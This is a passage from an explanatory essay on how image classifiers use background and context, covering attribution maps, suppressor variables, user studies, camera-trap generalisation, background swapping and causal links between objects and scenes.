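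With ScoreCAM, one of the methods, the share was below 40% for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and above 60% for one trained only on the nine broad classes. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the second kind of network relied more on backgrounds. The share was also about 20% higher for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones. That makes sense if misleading backgrounds caused some of the mistakes, because each map explained the class that the network had predicted.

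Even when a picture's background was entirely black, more than 30% of the attribution fell on it. The result was similar when noise or an average colour replaced the black, and it appeared in both convolutional networks and transformers. Adhikari and Mopuri mainly blame the attribution methods, but at least three other explanations are possible.

The simplest explanation for attribution on the background is that the maps are blurred. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid is 32 pixels wide. Suppose a square object fills 40% of the picture and its highlight extends half a cell past each edge. About 33% of the attribution then falls on the background, even if the network used only the object. For an object that fills 10% of the picture, the share is 53%. But Adhikari and Mopuri found similar background shares for large and small objects, so blurring probably isn't the whole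 explanation. This kind of blurring also doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, which gives every pixel its own value.

Alternatively, the network may use the object's outline. An edge is a difference between the pixels on its two sides, so the black pixels next to a dog are part of the evidence for the dog's shape. A map that highlights them may be accurate, even though they count towards the context share.

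The black itself may also influence predictions. Many networks subtract an average colour from each picture, which turns black into a strong negative value, and a network may associate dark surroundings with particular classes. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 88.1% on black backgrounds, so the replacement did affect predictions, but losing useful scenery could also explain the drop.

The location of the attribution would help to separate these explanations. Blurring and outlines should produce a band around the object, while a response to black could extend to the corners. A tester could then change the colour of a distant corner that is bright on the map. If the class score hardly moves, the method is probably at fault. Without this test, a context share of 30% can't count as a measurement of how much the network relied on context. Differences between networks are more informative,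 provided that the method, the pictures and the treatment of negative values stay the same.

### An input that cancels noise

Adhikari and Mopuri compare the black backgrounds to suppressor variables, which are inputs with no statistical link to the label that a model uses to cancel noise in another input. Suppose a classifier has to tell light-coloured skateboards from dark ones in rooms with different lighting. Let y be +1 for a light board and −1 for a dark one, and let n be the lighting. The camera records

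board brightness x₁ = y + n

wall brightness x₂ = n

The wall alone reveals nothing about the board, because light and dark boards are equally common in every kind of lighting. But the best classifier subtracts it:

S = x₁ − x₂ = y

If the lighting is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, a classifier that uses only the sign of the board's brightness has 63% accuracy. Also using the wall's brightness raises this to 100%. For example, when the board's brightness is 4, a wall brightness of 3 means the board is light, and a wall brightness of 5 means it is dark.

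For a light board with n = 3, the gradient is +1 for the board and −1 for the wall. Multiplying the gradients by the inputs gives 4 and −3, so 43% of the absolute attribution falls on the wall, which is unrelated to the label.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) treats this as a failure. It adopts a definition from earlier work by Rick Wilming and colleagues, in which an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that standard, the wall's attribution should be zero. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested a range of methods on synthetic data of this kind. LIME, gradients, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation all assigned importance to the suppressors.

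One reply to the critics is that the classifier does use the wall. In the same light, a dark board has a brightness of 2 and a score of 2 − 3 = −1. Without the wall, the score would be +2 and the classifier would call the board light. A map that left out the wall would therefore misrepresent how the classifier works. A map that included it would give a useful warning that the classifier could fail if someone shone a lamp on the wall but not on the board. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) shares the critics' view but accepts that optimal models may rely on suppressors.

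The two sides are answering different questions. The critics want to know which parts of the image carry information about the label, and an attribution map doesn't show that. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of tissue might conclude that it is diseased when the network only used it to correct for the scanner's brightness. *Explainable AI needs formalization* adds that changing such an input would not affect the real-world condition. The other side wants to know what influenced the class score, and for that question the wall is a context cue and deserves attribution.

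Suppressors also don't fully explain the black backgrounds. The wall helps because it varies with the lighting on the board, but a background that is the same black in every picture contains no information about the noise in any one of them. The network may still apply weights it learned from ordinary scenes, however.

### What people conclude from the maps

An accurate map is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The classifier got two of the ten wrong, labeling a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

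| | Before seeing LIME's maps | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps probably helped, but the conditions were favourable. The cue was large, easy to name and visible in the pictures, and almost half of the students had already thought of it. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may have come from taking a second look.

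In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds and 4 for a normal model. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the background-reliant model's maps highlighted unexpected areas, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predicted labels were visibly wrong.

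The 2022 study repeated the rating task with 200 people and told half of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

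Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who didn't know about the cue, and that only TCAV was effective for those who did. This conclusion is fair if an effective explanation must lead people to reject the model. SmoothGrad did lower the cue-reliant model's median rating from 4 to 3, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt, but a neutral rating would not stop anyone from using the model.

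Ratings also reflect people's caution as well as their understanding. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Julien Colin and colleagues, 2022) measured understanding more directly by asking people to predict a classifier's answers on new pictures after studying examples with or without maps. Some kinds of map helped with a biased husky-wolf classifier and with one that identified leaves. None helped people predict an ImageNet classifier's answers on pictures chosen to include its mistakes. The benefit depends on the task as well as the method, and the husky-wolf task seems to be one of the easier ones.

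Showing people the most similar training pictures may be an easier alternative to attribution maps. According to the 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, a large user study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues found that the maps were no more effective than this. For the misclassified sheep, similar training pictures could have revealed the red square without a map.

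## Deciding whether the use of context is an error

To rate a classifier, the participants in these studies had to judge both whether it relied on the background and whether that was a reason to reject it. Researchers can test the first with planted cues and edited photographs, but the second depends on the classifier's purpose. Suppose the score for "boat" drops by 3 points when the water in a photograph is replaced with grass. This reliance on water is a fault in a system that counts boats in a repair yard, but it may help a harbour camera pick out distant boats in fog.

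### Four standards

At least four standards are available for deciding whether a classifier should use a cue:

- Meaning: is the cue part of what the label means?
- Stability: will the cue accompany the label where people use the classifier, as it did in training?
- Causation: does the cue help bring about the object's presence or result from it, or do the two merely appear together?
- Fairness: does relying on the cue produce more errors for some groups of people, or make an answer depend on a trait that should not matter?

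The table applies them to four cues from earlier sections.

| Cue | Part of the meaning? | Stable in use? | Causal link? | Fair to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water for "boat" | No | At a harbour, but not in a repair yard | Yes, boats go where there is water | Usually no concern |
| Court for "basketball" | No, if the label means the ball | In match photographs, but not in a shop | Yes, players bring balls to courts | No concern about the court itself |
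| Person for "skateboard" | No | In action shots, but not for boards on a shelf | Yes, riders bring boards | Depends on which property of the person matters |
| Watermark for "horse" | No | Only in pictures from the same source | No, both come from one picture collection | Usually no concern |

None of the four cues meets the standard of meaning, so anyone who applied only that standard would treat water the same way as a watermark. The core and spurious labels in Salient ImageNet come close to this.

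Stability depends on where people use the classifier. Even the watermark counts as stable if the classifier only sorts pictures from the collection that added it. Most people would still object to relying on the watermark, presumably because the collection could drop it without any change to horses. The causal standard accounts for that objection.

A stable cue can also be unfair. A rule based only on gender would label 85.5% of the earlier doctor and nurse pictures correctly, but it would get every male nurse and every female doctor wrong. It would be equally accurate and equally unfair in a hospital where the proportions of men and women in each job matched those in the pictures.

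For "basketball", both the court and a player's skin colour lie outside the ball's mask. A context share therefore includes attribution to either one without distinguishing them, although only the use of skin colour raises a question of fairness.

### When the object is hard to see

The first argument for using context comes from human vision. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) asked people to name the object at a marked position in a photograph shown for a fifth of a second. Some participants saw only the box around the object, and others saw the whole photograph.

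For the smallest objects, accuracy was 14% with the box alone and 4.7 times as high, or about 66%, with the whole photograph. For the largest, it was 67% with the box alone and only 1.1 times as high with the whole photograph. Moderately blurring the surroundings made no measurable difference, and their benefit disappeared only when the blur was heavy.

The review *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* also describes objects that people recognise easily in a scene but can't recognise in isolation. Markov and Võ (2025) note in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* that later researchers criticised the method of the early experiments on this effect and struggled to replicate the effect. Those experiments used line drawings and a fixed choice of answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues used photographs and let people type any word. Some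 participants may still have guessed "mouse" from the desk without seeing the mouse any better. But users of a classifier often want a well-founded guess.

Probability theory gives the same pattern. If an animal's appearance and its location are independent once the species is known, then

odds of coyote over dog = (ratio from appearance) × (ratio from location)

An animal in a blurred image might look twice as much like a coyote as like a dog, while one in a sharp image might look a thousand times as much like a coyote. The table gives the resulting probability of "coyote" for each image at two locations.

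| Appearance | Coyotes 9 times as common | Dogs 9 times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred (2 to 1) | 95% | 18% |
| Sharp (1,000 to 1) | 99.99% | 99.1% |

The location largely determines the answer when the animal is blurred, but has little effect when the animal is sharp. By this reasoning, a classifier is in error if its answer follows the location despite a clear view of the animal, or if it applies one region's ratio in another.

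Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, built a network along similar lines. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its context together, then combines them:

final prediction = p × (object alone) + (1 − p) × (object and context)

Here p is the network's confidence in the first prediction. Suppose a mug floats in mid-air, and the probability of "mug" is 0.9 from the object alone but 0.2 with the context. If p is 0.8, the final probability is 0.76, and if p is 0.1, it is 0.27. The network needs a box marking the object, which an ordinary image classifier does not have. It also must learn p from its training pictures, so p could be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

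### Labels that depend on relations

For some labels, context is part of the meaning, so a classifier that ignored everything outside one object could not learn them. In an example from Tomaszewska and Biecek, the person wearing a stethoscope is probably a doctor, and the person it touches is probably a patient. Similarly, whether a train is entering or leaving a tunnel depends on the order of the engine, the carriages and the tunnel.

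They therefore argue that explanations should report how objects relate to each other as well as which regions are important. To show the problem, they trained two networks to estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle in street photographs and applied five attribution methods, including LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients. When a network correctly placed the nearest vehicle 8 to 20 metres away, LIME highlighted that vehicle, but a network that only had to tell cars from planes could have produced the same map.

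The only evidence is a few example maps, and the highlighted vehicle may well have been the right region. The maps don't show whether the network used the vehicle's apparent size, its vertical position in the picture or the road in front of it. Editing the picture to change one of these at a time could help tell them apart.

The choice of label matters for the skateboard too. A rider is context for "skateboard" but part of the meaning of "skateboarding". If the training pictures for the two labels are nearly the same, the two classifiers may produce nearly the same maps, but only the "skateboard" classifier would fail the standard of meaning by relying on the rider.

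### Animals at new locations

The case against relying on context is clearest when a classifier is used in a new place. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested this with camera traps, which are cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each camera is fixed, so all the pictures from one location have nearly the same background. No photographer chooses the framing.

The researchers selected 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images and 15 classes of animal. They trained a convolutional network on pictures taken at ten of these locations on even-numbered days. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same ten locations on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine new locations. The table gives the error rates.

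| Input | Familiar locations | New locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 points |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the loss. But the mix differed from one location to another, so a particular rock or bush could predict the species in the training pictures.

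Cropping removed most of the background and cut the difference roughly in half, which is consistent with the network relying on background. But cropping also enlarges the animal and removes the need to locate it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the background. The remaining 11 points could come from background inside the box, or from the lighting and camera angle. In relative terms, error increased more for the crops (140%) than for whole images (115%).

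In a further test on cropped images, using four times as many training images from the same locations raised accuracy at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

One practical response is to detect the animal before identifying it. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed a general animal detector followed by a classifier trained on a small set of labelled images. The network in the 2018 study is now old, but identifying animals at new locations remains a research problem. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the same collection as a test, along with pictures from the Serengeti.

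These results also matter for cameras in familiar places, where the most important picture may show a species that has never appeared there before. A network that relied on the location would tend to mislabel it as a species usually seen there. A link between location and species that is stable on average is therefore not enough when the purpose is to notice change.

### Does the foreground alone determine the label?

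Methods that suppress the background often assume that only the object matters. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) explicitly assumes that an image's foreground causally determines its label, while the background determines a separate attribute, such as "water" or "land".

Their method, AutoBackSwap, has four steps:

1. A person marks which patches contain the object in a few hundred training images.
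2. A small network learns from these to separate foreground from background in all the others.
3. An inpainter fills the hole in each background.
4. The classifier trains on objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

For the Waterbirds dataset, marking 287 images took one person just over four hours. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in percent, overall and for the worst combination of bird and background. For the last two columns, the training set contained no mismatched birds, such as a landbird on water. The rival method by Chang and colleagues (2021) also edits foregrounds and backgrounds but requires an exact outline of every bird.

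| Training | Worst group | Overall | Worst group, no mismatches | Overall, no mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

AutoBackSwap's main advantage is that it hardly needed the mismatched birds. It performed no worse overall than ordinary training, but was 0.7 points less accurate than the rival method when mismatched birds were available.

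However, this accuracy does not measure how well a classifier does where the background remains a good guide. In the full training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, but Roder and Schweighofer chose not to weight their test results to that mix. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 99% of matched birds and 80% of mismatched ones right, while a classifier that ignores the background gets 95% of both. The second classifier is more accurate on an even mix (95% to 89.5%) but less accurate on the training mix (95% to 98%). In the ImageNet-9 experiments, training on random backgrounds did lower accuracy on the original pictures.

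The assumption combines two claims. The first is that the object determines the correct label. This is true in Waterbirds, where the label is the type of bird that the dataset's makers pasted in, but false for the doctor and the patient. The second is that the object's pixels are enough to recognise it, which is false for the blurred coyote. According to Beery and colleagues, biologists who label camera-trap pictures identify an unclear animal by looking at a clearer picture from the same sequence, so the label comes from information outside the image.

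Background swapping also leaves every cue on the object in place. A network that tells nurses from doctors by their hairstyles could still do so after the background is swapped, if the person is the foreground. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that their method could reduce failures on underrepresented groups, but their experiments cover only birds, dogs and vehicles. They warn users not to treat it as a general solution.

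### Causes, effects and coincidences

Researchers often call a cue spurious if it has no causal link to the label, but context can be causally linked to an object in either direction. Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016), in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, define the direction by what would disappear if an object were removed from the real scene. C(A, B) is the number of images in which B would disappear if A were removed, and A causes the presence of B if C(A, B) is sufficiently greater than C(B, A). For example, a car could not be above a river without the bridge, but the bridge would remain without the car.

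They call a feature causal if it causes the object to be present and anticausal if it results from the object. Asphalt is causal for cars. Wheels and shadows are both anticausal, but a wheel is part of the car and a shadow is context, so the distinction between causal and anticausal features doesn't match the one between context and object.

The researchers could not remove bridges from thousands of real scenes, so they looked for statistical signs of causal direction. If an effect equals some function of its cause plus noise that is independent of the cause, then modelling the cause as a function of the effect usually leaves noise that is not independent of the effect. They trained a network to recognise these signs in artificial data, and it gave the correct direction for 79% of a set of real cause-and-effect pairs.

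They then applied it to 512 image features and 20 kinds of object in COCO photographs, and selected the 1% of features that looked most causal and the 1% that looked most anticausal for each object. Blacking out the object or its surroundings showed which of the two each feature depended on. In all 20 classes, the anticausal features depended more on the object than the causal ones did. Dependence on context showed no consistent pattern.

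The researchers estimated the probability of getting this result by chance at about one in a million. The estimate treats the classes as 20 independent tests, but they share the same features and many of the same photographs, so the true figure is probably higher. When the researchers selected 20% of the features instead of 1%, the pattern held in 16 of the 20 classes. The method's strongest links between whole objects included "television causes chair", which is implausible as a literal causal claim.

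A causal link between a cue and an object doesn't determine whether a classifier should use the cue. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) asks whether a car sinking in the ocean should get a low "car score" because of its unusual surroundings. Roads cause cars to be present, but a car can also appear without a road. The direction of causation doesn't determine whether to use a cue either, since a boat's wake is an effect of the boat and much better evidence for one than open water is. The more useful distinction is between links that arise in the scene, like the one between water and boats, and links that arise from how someone collected the pictures, like the one between the watermark and the horse.

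Dependence can also be much stronger in one direction. Bhattad, Preechakul and Efros (2025), in *Visual Jenga*, point out that most pictures of cups include a table, while few pictures of tables include a cup:

P(table | cup) ≫ P(cup | table)

The earlier COCO figures imply the same for skateboards. A skateboard is strong evidence for a person, since nearly all the skateboard pictures include one, but a person is weak evidence for a skateboard because only about 5.5% of the pictures with a person contain a skateboard.

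Bhattad and colleagues used this asymmetry to decide which objects can be removed from a scene without leaving others unsupported. Their method erases one object, has an inpainter fill the gap 16 times and compares the results with the original. If the fills vary widely, the rest of the scene does not require that object, so it can be removed first. The inpainter replaces an erased cat on a table with many different objects, but it usually replaces an erased table with another table.

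The method chose the right object in 91.3% of 668 indoor pairs, and a rule of always removing the smaller object did almost as well, at 90.1%. The difference was larger when the task was to empty whole scenes. People judged 40 of the method's 56 sequences (71%) plausible, compared with 43% for the size rule.

The method's developers acknowledge that it relies on what tends to appear together, not on physics. For example, the overall counts suggest that the skateboard depends on the person, although physically the rider depends on the board. In a single photograph, a rider crouching in mid-air may lead the inpainter to restore a board, which would reverse the dependence that the counts suggest.

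### Checking one suspicious map

Suppose a map for "skateboard" is bright on the rider. The following procedure would show whether the classifier relies on the rider and whether that is a problem:

1. Name the cue as narrowly as possible, for example as the rider's pose instead of "the rider", because each property needs its own edit.
2. Edit the cue and record the class score before and after. Use at least two kinds of fill, and make an edit of the same size in an unimportant part of the picture. If that control changes the score as much, the editing may be responsible.
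3. Repeat the edits on many images, chosen without looking at their maps. With 100 images, the share of changed predictions has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.
4. Test the object without its context and the context without the object.
5. Apply the four standards to a specific use of the classifier.

The fourth step needs both tests because they reveal different errors. The toy classifier gives a board alone a score of 4 and a person alone a score of 3. If it reports a skateboard whenever the score exceeds 3.5, it gets both cases right. With a threshold of 4.5 it misses the board alone, and with a threshold of 2.5 it reports a skateboard for a person alone. Changing the threshold changes the errors even though the classifier's score relies on people to the same extent.

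In the last step, an archive of sports photographs might accept the version with a threshold of 4.5, because nearly every board in its images has a rider. A lost-property office that photographs boards on a shelf could not use it, and might lower the threshold or retrain the classifier with an overlap penalty or edited images. If the edits showed that the score depended on the rider's skin colour, the archive should reject the classifier too, even if its average accuracy were high.
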